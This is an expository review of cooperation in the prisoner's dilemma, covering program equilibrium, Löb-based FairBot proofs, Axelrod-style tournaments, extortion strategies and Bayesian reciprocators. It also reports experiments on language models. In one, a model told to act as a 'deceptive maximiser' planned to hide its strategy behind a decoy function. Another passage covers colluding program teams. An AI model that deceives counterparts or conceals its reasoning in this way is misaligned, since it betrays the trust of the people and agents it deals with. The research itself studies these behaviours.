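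Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave similarity scores to nine language models playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other player's choice as independent of its own. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of games, but never cooperated at 100% similarity.

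Many models treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. With a score of b, a player who reasons this way in the donation game expects 3b − 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it should cooperate when b is above 1/3. A few models assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite, which raises the threshold to 2/3. Kundu and colleagues built an equilibrium concept on the more common reading, in which a player considering a new strategy expects the other to adopt it too with probability b. The concept is the same as a Nash equilibrium at b = 0, and at b = 1 players choose the strategy that is best if everyone adopts it.

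A similarity score justifies cooperation only if it helps predict how the other player will act in the game. The researchers told five of the models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that such a score was meaningless. Even these two sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. Models that compared themselves with others by reading answers and explanations also tended to find the others very similar, even on difficult exam questions where their answers often differed. An agent that cooperates because of such a score can be exploited in much the same way as one that trusts an easily copied handshake.

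## Agents that can read each other's programs

A similarity score gives a policy a single number about its opponent. An agent that can read its opponent's whole program has much more information, because it can work out what the opponent will do.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied games in which each player writes a program to choose their action. Because programs are stored as files, each one can read the others before it chooses. In these games, a program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the idea in 1988.

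Submitting a program commits its owner, because the owner can't intervene once the programs have read each other. No court or other third party has to enforce an agreement afterwards, but something must guarantee that the program the opponent reads is the one that runs.

### Cooperating with exact copies

Tennenholtz's main example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If Ann and Ben both submit this program in the donation game, the texts match and each gets 2. If Ben submits anything else, Ann's program defects and he gets at most 0. The two programs are therefore an equilibrium, even though the game lasts only one round.

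A secret handshake fails in the donation game because an impostor can give it and then defect. An impostor can't exploit copy-checking programs this way, because any program with exactly the same text would also cooperate with its copies. Like players with a handshake, copy-checking programs can invade a population of defectors from any starting share.

Tennenholtz proved that programs like this can support many other outcomes, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could limit them to, which is 0 in the donation game. For example, Ann's program could always cooperate while Ben's cooperates half the time, giving her 0.5 and him 2.5. If either owner submits a different program, the other's program defects. Ann would then get at most 0, so she has no reason to change hers. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so being able to read programs makes cooperation possible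 but doesn't guarantee it.

Copy-checking is fragile because it depends on a program's exact wording. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the program would defect against a version of itself that differed only by a comment, a note in the code that doesn't affect what the program does. Suppose 60% of a population uses one wording and 40% another. The first group averages 1.2 and the second 0.8, so the first takes over, although everyone would have earned 2 if the two groups had recognised each other.

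Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* studies programs that run the opponent's program to see what it does. Such programs treat two opponents the same if they act the same, even if their code differs. But if two programs each wait for the result of running the other, neither finishes.

A little randomness keeps two programs from simulating each other forever. Suppose each program cooperates outright 1% of the time, and otherwise simulates the other and copies its answer. Each new simulation has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain lasts about 100 steps on average. The chain ends only when a program cooperates outright, and every earlier step copies that answer, so both programs cooperate. Against a defector, such a program cooperates 1% of the time and loses only 0.01 on average.

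### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so what each can prove depends on what the other can prove. This circularity might seem to make both searches fail, leaving both programs to defect.

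They cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to proof systems that can describe their own proofs. For any statement P, if such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) applies Löb's theorem to the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If that statement had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, because the proof shows that the other program cooperates. The statement would then be true. The system can carry out this reasoning because it assumes only that FairBot would act on a proof, not that one exists. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove that both FairBots cooperate. Each program finds that proof and cooperates.

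The proof avoids an endless regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "If there is a proof of L, then both FairBots cooperate."

1. Suppose there is a proof of L. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that the proof exists. Combining this with L gives a proof that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If there is a proof that both FairBots cooperate, they find it and cooperate.
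3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if there is a proof of L, both FairBots cooperate. But that is exactly what L states, so these steps are a proof of L.
4. Since there is a proof of L, both FairBots cooperate.

Löb's theorem can also lead to defection. A program could reverse FairBot's rule and cooperate unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two such programs defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's. A proof that both will defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

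A real program can't search forever, so *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends the result to programs that look only for proofs up to a certain length. Two FairBots still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this for a fully specified proof system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Checking every possible proof up to the limit would take an impractical amount of computation, so researchers establish what these programs would do by reasoning about them instead of running them.

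### Why a defector can't invade

In the donation game, the payoffs to the program on the left are as follows.

| | Against cooperator | Against defector | Against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| **Defector** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 |

FairBots get 2 from each other, while a defector among them gets 0, so rare defectors can't invade. Even if defectors make up a tenth of the population, they earn 0 and FairBots average 1.8. But FairBots can spread in a population of defectors, because even at 1% of the population they average 0.02 while the defectors earn 0.

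As with Danielson's conditional cooperators, a rare defector can spread if unconditional cooperators exceed two-thirds of the population. But defectors lower the payoff of cooperators while gaining no advantage over FairBots. Cooperators therefore become rarer relative to FairBots, until defectors have too few cooperators to exploit and die out. Under the replicator dynamics, any mix of the three that includes some FairBots ends in full cooperation.

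PrudentBot, from *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, is a stricter version of FairBot. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3, where FairBot gets 2. Like Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, it also stops unconditional cooperators from building up and attracting defectors.

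For the second test, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot would defect against a defector, which requires proving that FairBot's search would fail. A proof system generally can't prove that its own searches will fail, because it would have to prove that it contains no contradictions. The original PrudentBot therefore uses a stronger system for the second test.

When proofs have a length limit, it is an open question whether the required proof is short enough. Duclaux and colleagues showed that if the proof is short enough, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies. If it isn't, PrudentBot defects against both. In that case, a population of PrudentBots would earn nothing, while a population of the simpler FairBots would earn 2 each.

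### The 2013 tournament

In 2013, members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, held a one-round prisoner's dilemma tournament with visible source code. The 21 entries were functions in the programming language Scheme. Each program played every other entry once. It read its opponent's code and had ten seconds to choose a move. If it crashed or ran out of time, it got the payoff for cooperating, while its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. The highest scorer won half a bitcoin.

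The winner, Margaret Sy, scored 39 points with a program that ignored its opponent's code and chose at random, defecting about 80% of the time. The programs in second and third place also chose at random.

Luck played a large part, since each pair met only once. Three identical programs that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28. When a participant reran the tournament 100 times, the original winner came third, averaging about 35 points.

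The program with the best average, about 37 points, cooperated only with unconditional cooperators. Against anyone else, it waited nine seconds and then defected, so an opponent that tried to simulate it more than once would run out of time. The delay lowered the opponent's score without raising the winner's, which made sense only because the prize went to whoever finished first. The runner-up, with about 36 points, was designed to check that its opponent could reproduce its own code, and then to copy what that opponent would do. In the original tournament, it defected against everyone. Its author had expected many more programs that copied their opponents, and more mutual cooperation.

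Several of the more elaborate programs failed because of bugs. One was supposed to test whether its opponent would cooperate in return, but crashed whenever it simulated a program that ran other code. One entrant had trouble getting a program to work in the tournament's version of Scheme and hastily removed most of its features. The simplified program cooperated with the program that defected against everyone.

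Even a program that worked properly could learn little by simulating an opponent that chose at random, because the opponent might cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the game. Some entrants had also put most of their effort into outwitting sophisticated opponents, but they mostly faced simple ones.

The tournament is weak evidence against program equilibrium because that concept assumes each owner correctly anticipates the other's program, and these entrants had to guess what 20 strangers would write. But the tournament shows that visible code isn't enough for cooperation if each program can't determine what the other's code will do.

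### Eight programs in one population

Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when a fixed set of programs competes under the replicator dynamics, using the payoffs of the donation game. Some of the programs in their study came from the 2013 tournament. The main set contained these eight:

| Program | When it cooperates |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot | always |
| DefectBot | never |
| TitForTatBot | if the opponent would cooperate with CooperateBot |
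| DBot | if the opponent would defect against DefectBot |
| OBot | if the opponent would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | if the opponent would defect against DefectBot, and would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it |
| FairBot, which they call DupocBot | if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate |
| CupodBot | unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect |

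Duclaux and colleagues proved the outcome of 34 of the 36 pairings, counting each program's match against a copy of itself. They wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. FairBot's matches with DBot and EBot depend on the same kind of open question about proof length as PrudentBot's do. For the main results, the researchers assumed that the proofs FairBot needs are too long for it to find.

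They then started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs. All of them reached full cooperation, with every agent earning 2. FairBot survived in all 1,000, and in 955 it shared the population with both CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. These three always cooperate with each other, so once the other programs have died out, selection no longer favors one over another.

FairBot protects CooperateBot and TitForTatBot from exploitation. DefectBot, DBot and EBot can all exploit a population of CooperateBots, and OBot can exploit a population of TitForTatBots, but none of the eight programs can do better against a population of FairBots than FairBots do themselves. In every equilibrium with full cooperation, both owners choose FairBot at least one time in nine.

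Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but none of the 1,000 populations ended there. When the researchers added two "troll" programs, the share reaching full cooperation fell slightly, to 97.5%. One of the trolls cooperates with everyone except FairBot, so a defector earns 3 against it and FairBot earns nothing. In a population of 90% defectors, 5% FairBots and 5% of these trolls, defectors earn 0.15 and FairBots earn 0.1. The trolls do worst and soon become scarce, but by then there may be so few FairBots left that their numbers recover extremely slowly.

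The result also changed little under the opposite assumption about proof length. In that case, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulations ended. Both checks used variations on the same small set of programs, so other sets could behave differently.

### Seeing only part of a program

An agent may know something about its opponent's program without being able to read all of it, which can leave room for impostors again. Suppose Ben can always replace his program with one that looks the same to Ann's but acts differently. He can then defect without changing what her program does. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both owners can do this, any equilibrium in which they don't randomise over programs has the same outcome as an equilibrium of the original game. In the donation game, that outcome is mutual defection.

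In the cases in between, each program had a set of probabilities for which of the eight programs it was facing. The probabilities were highest for programs that resembled the true opponent, either in behavior or in code structure. Each program also had a level of caution. At a caution of 0.8, it cooperated only if there was at least an 80% chance that the opponent was one it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity for certain.

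Transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions, so a transparency of 0.48 provides as much information, on average, as a little under one and a half questions.

When caution was 0.8 and probabilities were based on behaviour, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection, and no sampled population reached full cooperation. At a transparency of 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every sampled population reached it. The other levels of caution had similar thresholds.

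| Caution | Transparency needed, based on behaviour | Transparency needed, based on code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need more information before they cooperate, and programs that require certainty need to know exactly whom they face. The change is probably so sudden because every program in a population uses the same yes-or-no rule. A program with a caution of 0.8 defects when the probability is 79% and cooperates when it is 80%. A population whose members differed in caution might change more gradually.

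Below the threshold, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection. In a few narrow ranges of low transparency, they instead cycled endlessly among four programs, and about a fifth of meetings ended in mutual cooperation. The single threshold also depends on the assumption about proof length. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but some ranges of low transparency also had cooperative equilibria at the higher levels of caution.

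### Programs written by language models

The programs in these studies follow rules that people designed. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), language models both read and wrote the programs.

They first tested how well models understand such code. Each model read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. The models were less accurate on strategies that involved chance.

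The researchers then had the model Kimi K2 write programs with one of three aims. Plain maximisers tried to get the highest score. Cooperative maximisers also aimed for a high score, but were told to cooperate where possible, not to deceive, and to defend themselves if attacked. Deceptive maximisers were invited to mislead their opponents, including through how they wrote their code.

Each pair of agents played ten matches and wrote new programs before each one. An agent could see its opponent's previous program and the results so far, and its new program could read the opponent's current one during the match. The researchers ran each pairing ten times in two games, a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other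 player loses 2.

All three types generally scored highest when paired with a cooperative maximiser. The other two types exploited cooperative maximisers to some extent, but deceptive maximisers did not do much better than their opponents overall. In one Coin Game match, a deceptive maximiser planned to predict its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simpler strategy. The finished program predicted the opponent's move but left out the decoy.

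Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to calculate how the three types would spread under the replicator dynamics. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperative and deceptive maximisers were both stable, so either type could remain dominant once it was common enough. In the Coin Game, plain maximisers took over from every starting mix. The researchers suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because strategies like tit-for-tat are effective there and easy to write, while the Coin Game requires reasoning about space and movement that is harder to express in a program.

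These results come from one model and two games, and the model's training data probably included many discussions of tit-for-tat. The types differ only in their instructions. A deceptive maximiser can write an honest program if that seems likely to score well, so the stability of this type doesn't show that deception itself is an advantage.

In a separate test, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs. These programs cooperated with each other in 85.5% of their moves, and after a round of mutual cooperation they almost always cooperated again. But the instructions also suggested starting cooperatively and falling back on tit-for-tat, so comparing code may have contributed little to the cooperation. The programs played only each other, so we don't know how they would have fared against an exploiter.

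In the main experiment too, programs relied on reading the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, although the agents kept adapting their strategies to what their opponents had done. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler and increasingly chose their moves based on the opponent's past moves instead of its code.

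## Repeated games and tournaments

Players who can't read each other's programs can still judge each other by past moves if they meet more than once. Repetition also gives a selfish player a reason to cooperate, because a partner can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds. A myopic agent ignores those rounds and always defects, while a far-sighted agent compares what it gains from defecting now with what it will lose later.

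### How likely another round has to be

Suppose Ben plays tit-for-tat in the donation game, and after each round there is a probability w that he and Ann will play another. Their match then lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. If Ann always cooperates, she gets 2 a round, or 2/(1 − w) in total. If she always defects, she gets 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. Cooperating is better when

2/(1 − w) > 3, which means w > 1/3.

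The same threshold applies if Ann defects once and then goes back to cooperating. She would gain 1 by defecting, but if there is a next round, which has probability w, Ben would defect in it while she cooperated, leaving her with −1 instead of 2. Her expected loss is 3w, so defecting once benefits her only if 3w is less than 1.

When w is above 1/3, a rare defector can't invade a population that plays tit-for-tat. But tit-for-tat also has trouble invading a population of defectors, because it loses 1 to each of them in the first round. If tit-for-tat players make up a share x of the population, they average 2x/(1 − w) − (1 − x) per match and defectors average 3x. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads only if x is above (1 − w)/(2w).

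| Chance of another round | Average length of a match | Share that tit-for-tat needs in order to spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5 rounds | 12.5% |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 5.6% |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 0.5% |

A smaller group can still spread if its members meet each other often enough. When matches average ten rounds, it is enough for slightly less than one in twenty of their meetings to be with each other.

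Mistakes are a serious problem for tit-for-tat. Suppose Ann and Ben both use it and Ben defects by accident. Ann defects in the next round, Ben retaliates in the round after, and they keep taking turns defecting. Each then averages 1 per round instead of 2 until another mistake changes the pattern. Generous tit-for-tat avoids this by sometimes forgiving a defection. In long matches, it can forgive up to two-thirds of defections before a selfish partner would do better by always defecting.

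### When both players know the last round

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that mutual defection is the only equilibrium if both players know how many rounds they will play. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect then. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

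In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), the economists David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that this reasoning can fail if selfish, rational players think there is a small chance that their partner is a reciprocator who plays tit-for-tat. They then cooperate until near the end, because acting like reciprocators themselves keeps their partner cooperating.

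The argument is simpler with a harsher reciprocator, who cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the match. Suppose Ann and Ben are both selfish, but each thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is a reciprocator of this kind. If Ann defects first, Ben learns that she is selfish and both defect from then on, so she gets at most 3. If she instead cooperates until Ben defects, she gets 2 in each of the n remaining rounds if he is a reciprocator, and loses 1 at worst if he isn't. Her expected payoff is at least

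0.1 × 2n − 0.9 × 1 = 0.2n − 0.9,

which is more than 3 if at least 20 rounds remain. Ben reasons in the same way, so in a match of 1,000 rounds both cooperate for at least the first 981. If each thought the chance was only 1%, they would cooperate until at most 199 rounds remained. The length of this final stretch depends on how likely they think a reciprocator is, and not on how long the match lasts.

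Ann and Ben therefore earn almost 2 a round because each suspects that the other might be less calculating than they are. If each were certain that the other was selfish and rational, they would earn nothing. But this suspicion may not last in an evolving population. A selfish player who defects first against a reciprocator gets 3 in that round while the reciprocator gets −1, so reciprocators can become rarer. Selfish players then have less reason to keep cooperating.

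### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. The first tournament had 14 entries and matches of 200 rounds. The second had 63 entries, and entrants didn't know how long matches would last. Each pair played five matches, averaging 151 rounds.

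Tit-for-tat won both tournaments. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it earned a high average score because most opponents cooperated with it. Axelrod attributed its success to never defecting first, retaliating, forgiving, not trying to outscore its opponent, and being simple enough for others to understand.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the tournament's original programs and reran it 25,000 times. The results varied because some of the programs choose at random. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the time, and a program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program acts much like tit-for-tat but has ways to escape mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks whether its opponent seems random or hostile, and if so it starts defecting.

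The other entries made the tournament especially favourable to tit-for-tat. On average, programs cooperated 75% of the time. Entrants knew that tit-for-tat had won the first tournament, and many designed programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it. When Knight and colleagues added one newer strategy to the original field, tit-for-tat still came first in 85% of cases, but this fell to 61% when they added three.

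Tit-for-tat did less well when each move had a 1% chance of going wrong. Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit-for-tat, and average cooperation fell to 65%. In a tournament of 272 strategies, Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries but came only 16th when there were no errors. When 5% of moves went wrong, one of the original entries came third. Some of Axelrod's entrants seem to have written programs that were too elaborate for cooperative opponents but well suited to a harsher field.

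Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, reanalysed the first tournament and concluded that tit-for-tat's success depended on the tournament's design, how the winner was chosen, and the exact payoffs.

### A team of programs

A 2004 tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work had 233 entries. Glynatsi and Knight (2020) recount in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* that a team from Southampton University submitted 60 of them. These programs could recognise each other, and they colluded to raise the score of one program in the group. Three of them took the top places.

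A simplified example shows how much such a team can help one member. In the standard tournament payoffs, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 5, and mutual cooperation gives each player 3. Suppose 59 helpers always cooperate with a favoured teammate that always defects on them, and that teammate averages 2.5 against the other 173 entries. Its overall average is then about 3.14, which is more than the 3 it would get if every player always cooperated.

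Critics objected that the team had broken the spirit of the game, in which the two prisoners can't communicate. The result is also weak evidence about which strategies would spread in a population. The helpers get nothing from the favourite. If each program's numbers grew with its own payoff, the helpers would tend to become rarer, and the favourite would lose its main source of points.

### Strategies trained by computer

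In *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017), Harper, Knight and colleagues used computers to search for strategies that scored well against a large collection of opponents. To find most of these strategies, they started with 40 candidates and ran 500 generations, each time keeping the best 10 and replacing the rest with altered and combined versions of those 10.

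The most successful strategy was a table that gives a move for each of the 64 combinations of the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two moves. Other trained strategies used small neural networks or machines that switch between a few internal states.

The researchers then ran a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds per match, and repeated it 50,000 times. The top 11 strategies were all trained. The best averaged 2.96 points a round, although it outscored only about 48 of its 175 opponents in their individual matches. Tit-for-tat never won the tournament. The trained strategies never defected first and cooperated with other strong players, but they learned to exploit weaker ones.

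The trained strategies had an advantage because their training had included many of the same opponents. When 5% of moves went wrong, a strategy designed by people to identify accidental defections usually won. It took six times as long to run as one of its closest trained rivals, and it didn't win when only 1% of moves went wrong.

Long memories can also help in evolving populations. In their 2018 study of strategies that developed handshakes, Knight and colleagues found that players with long memories and complex behaviour outperformed many strategies that do well in two-player matches. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies* describes a trained strategy that remembers only two rounds but scored higher than nearly all the others studied. Adding it to a large population raised the average payoff.

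### What winning strategies have in common

A strategy may win a single tournament because of the opponents it happened to face. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reduces the role of luck by using about 45,600 tournaments. Each field contained between 3 and 195 randomly chosen strategies and competed in four formats, with or without errors and with fixed or random match lengths.

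Trained strategies took 10 of the top 15 places in error-free matches of fixed length. Tit-for-tat typically finished about a third of the way down the field in this format, according to the earlier paper by Glynatsi and Knight. No strategy did well in every format. The winners shared several features, some of which contradict Axelrod's advice.

| Axelrod's advice | What the winners did |
|---|---|
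| Don't defect first | They followed this advice when matches were long or there were no errors |
| Return both cooperation and defection | They retaliated readily in short matches and forgave more when there were errors |
| Don't try to outscore your opponent | They tried to a little, probably by exploiting weak opponents |
| Don't be too clever | Many used complex rules |

In most formats, the winner cooperated about as often as the average strategy in the tournament. This may help explain why tit-for-tat did well in Axelrod's tournaments. By copying its opponents, it cooperates about as often as they do, and others rarely exploit it. A strategy that waits for two defections before retaliating cooperates too much.

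These findings describe what winners tended to do. They don't show that changing one of these features alone would make a strategy finish higher.

### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, discovered strategies that let one player enforce a fixed relation between both players' long-run payoffs, whatever the opponent does. An extortioner chooses the relation so that its gain over mutual defection is always a set multiple of the opponent's.

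A threefold extortioner in the donation game can follow a simple rule. It defects in the first round and after every defection by its opponent, and it cooperates 60% of the time after its opponent cooperates. If the opponent cooperates in a share q of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a share 0.6q. Their average payoffs per round are then

- extortioner: 3q − 0.6q = 2.4q
- opponent: 3 × 0.6q − q = 0.8q.

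The extortioner gets three times as much as its opponent, however often the opponent cooperates. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which gives it 0.8 and the extortioner 2.4. If two extortioners meet, each cooperates only 60% as often as the other. In the long run, this is possible only if neither cooperates, so both get 0.

An extortioner can be greedier by returning cooperation less often, but it then gives its victim less reason to cooperate.

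| How often the extortioner returns cooperation | Extortioner's payoff from a full cooperator | Full cooperator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (tit-for-tat) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 2.6 | 0.2 |

If it returned cooperation less than a third of the time, its opponent would do better by always defecting.

Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gives no advantage against a player who responds only to the last round, because any longer-memory strategy gets the same average result as some strategy with a memory of one round. Long-memory strategies have still succeeded in tournaments, where a player faces many opponents and memory helps it tell them apart and treat them differently.

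Like a rigid hawk, an extortioner gains by keeping its strategy fixed while its opponent adapts. Press and Dyson simulated opponents that repeatedly made small changes to raise their own scores, without considering how the extortioner might respond. With the standard tournament payoffs and an extortioner that took five times its opponent's gain over mutual defection, every opponent ended up cooperating fully. The extortioner averaged 3.94 and its opponent 1.59, compared with 3 each for mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens.

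An opponent who understands what the extortioner is doing can refuse to cooperate. Against the threefold extortioner, Ann gives up 0.8 a round by refusing, and the extortioner loses 2.4. Her refusal may persuade an extortioner who is watching her moves to offer better terms, but she gains nothing by it if the extortioner has fixed its strategy and stopped watching.

### Extortioners in a population

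These are the average payoffs per round to the player named on the left, in matches long enough that the first few rounds hardly matter.

| | Against cooperator | Against extortioner | Against tit-for-tat | Against defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 2 | 0.8 | 2 | −1 |
| **Extortioner** | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Defector** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Extortioners can't completely replace unconditional cooperators. In a population of extortioners, everyone earns 0 and a rare cooperator earns 0.8, so cooperators spread. The population settles at one-third extortioners and two-thirds cooperators, with everyone earning 1.6. A rare defector would earn 2 in this mixed population and invade. Extortioners can't invade a population that plays tit-for-tat, because they would earn 0 while the residents earn 2.

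In the evolutionary studies that Hilbe and colleagues describe, more cooperative strategies also replace extortioners. This can eventually lead to generous strategies, which also fix the relation between the two players' payoffs but never outscore their opponents. Extortioners can still succeed if they never change their strategy or change it more slowly than their opponents do.

### Extortion against people

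When Hilbe and colleagues matched people with extortionate and generous programs, the generous programs earned over 18% more. The 60 participants each played 60 rounds without knowing that their opponent was a program. Both kinds of program gave people similar financial reasons to cooperate, but people cooperated only 34% of the time with extortionate programs and 68% of the time with generous ones.

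The difference persisted as people gained experience. In the last ten rounds, a third of those facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program. Refusing to cooperate hurt the extortioner more than it hurt the participant. Against the stronger extortioner, a participant who cooperated 10 percentage points less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and lowered the program's payoff by about 2.9 cents.

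People may resist extortion less if they think there is nobody to punish. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, participants knew they were facing a computer and played for longer. They eventually cooperated about as often with extortioners as with generous programs, and more than half of the extortioners got a higher average score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

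The incentives also matter when people do the extorting. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that human extortioners earned less than generous players unless they got a bonus for outscoring their partner. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, cooperation broke down.

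### Inferring a partner's motives

Tit-for-tat and extortion both respond to a partner's actions without inferring the partner's motives. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues designed the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that tries to infer those motives. It values its own payoff plus B times its partner's payoff, where B is its estimate of the probability that its partner is also a Bayesian Reciprocator.

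In the donation game, cooperating changes this total by 3B − 1, so the agent cooperates when B is above 1/3. It starts with B at 0.5 and updates the estimate using Bayes' rule. Suppose the only other types are selfish players and altruists, each with a starting probability of 0.25, and 2.5% of moves go wrong.

- If the partner defects in the first round, B falls to about 0.05 and the agent stops cooperating.
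- If both cooperate in the first round and the partner defects in the second, B is 0.5 and the agent keeps cooperating.
- If both cooperate for two rounds before the partner defects, B is about 0.66, because the defection was probably an accident.

The agent also has to consider what its partner believes. If Ann defects on Ben by accident and he then defects on her, he might be selfish, or he might be a reciprocator who now thinks she is selfish. To judge which is more likely, the agent works out what its partner would have concluded from the events they both saw.

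Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues first tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in games whose options and payoffs changed every time. Tit-for-tat has no rule for such games because no move is labelled "cooperate" or "defect". In a population of ten that also included selfish players and altruists, the Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type if each pair played at least three games. When each pair played nine games, it stayed ahead of selfish players until about 30% of moves went wrong.

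It could also sustain cooperation between players who met only once, as long as enough others saw what they did. Mistakes in observation did more damage than mistakes in action, because they left players with different beliefs about the same person. Even when everyone could observe every game, selfish players took over once observers misread about 7.5% of moves.

The researchers then added the Bayesian Reciprocator to populations of 100 playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Its rivals included unconditional cooperators and defectors, ordinary and generous tit-for-tat, Pavlov, and an extortioner. It was the most common type in nearly all the conditions tested. Cooperation among the simpler strategies collapsed when more than 10% of moves went wrong, but the Bayesian Reciprocator still outperformed them at two to three times that error rate. Defectors remained the most common type when matches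 were very short or errors were very frequent.

The agent's initial list of possible partners included every type in the simulation, so it only had to work out which one it was facing. This gave it a considerable advantage over a stranger in a real population. The researchers also didn't deduct anything from the agent's payoff for the extra computation, and they didn't test it against an opponent designed to win its trust and then defect just rarely enough for each defection to look like an accident.

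## Steering opponents that learn

An extortioner gains because its opponent keeps changing how it plays to get a higher payoff. How far a player can steer such an opponent depends on what the opponent adjusts. Some learners adjust only how often they cooperate or defect, choosing more often whichever action has given them higher payoffs. Others adjust a whole strategy for repeated play, including, for example, how often to cooperate after a partner defects. In the donation game, the first kind of learner always ends up defecting, but the right partner can lead the second kind to cooperate.

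### Learning actions and learning strategies

Computer scientists usually judge learners over actions by their regret. Ann's regret is what she would have earned by playing her best single action in every round, assuming everyone else had moved as they did, minus what she actually earned. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer, whatever its opponents do.

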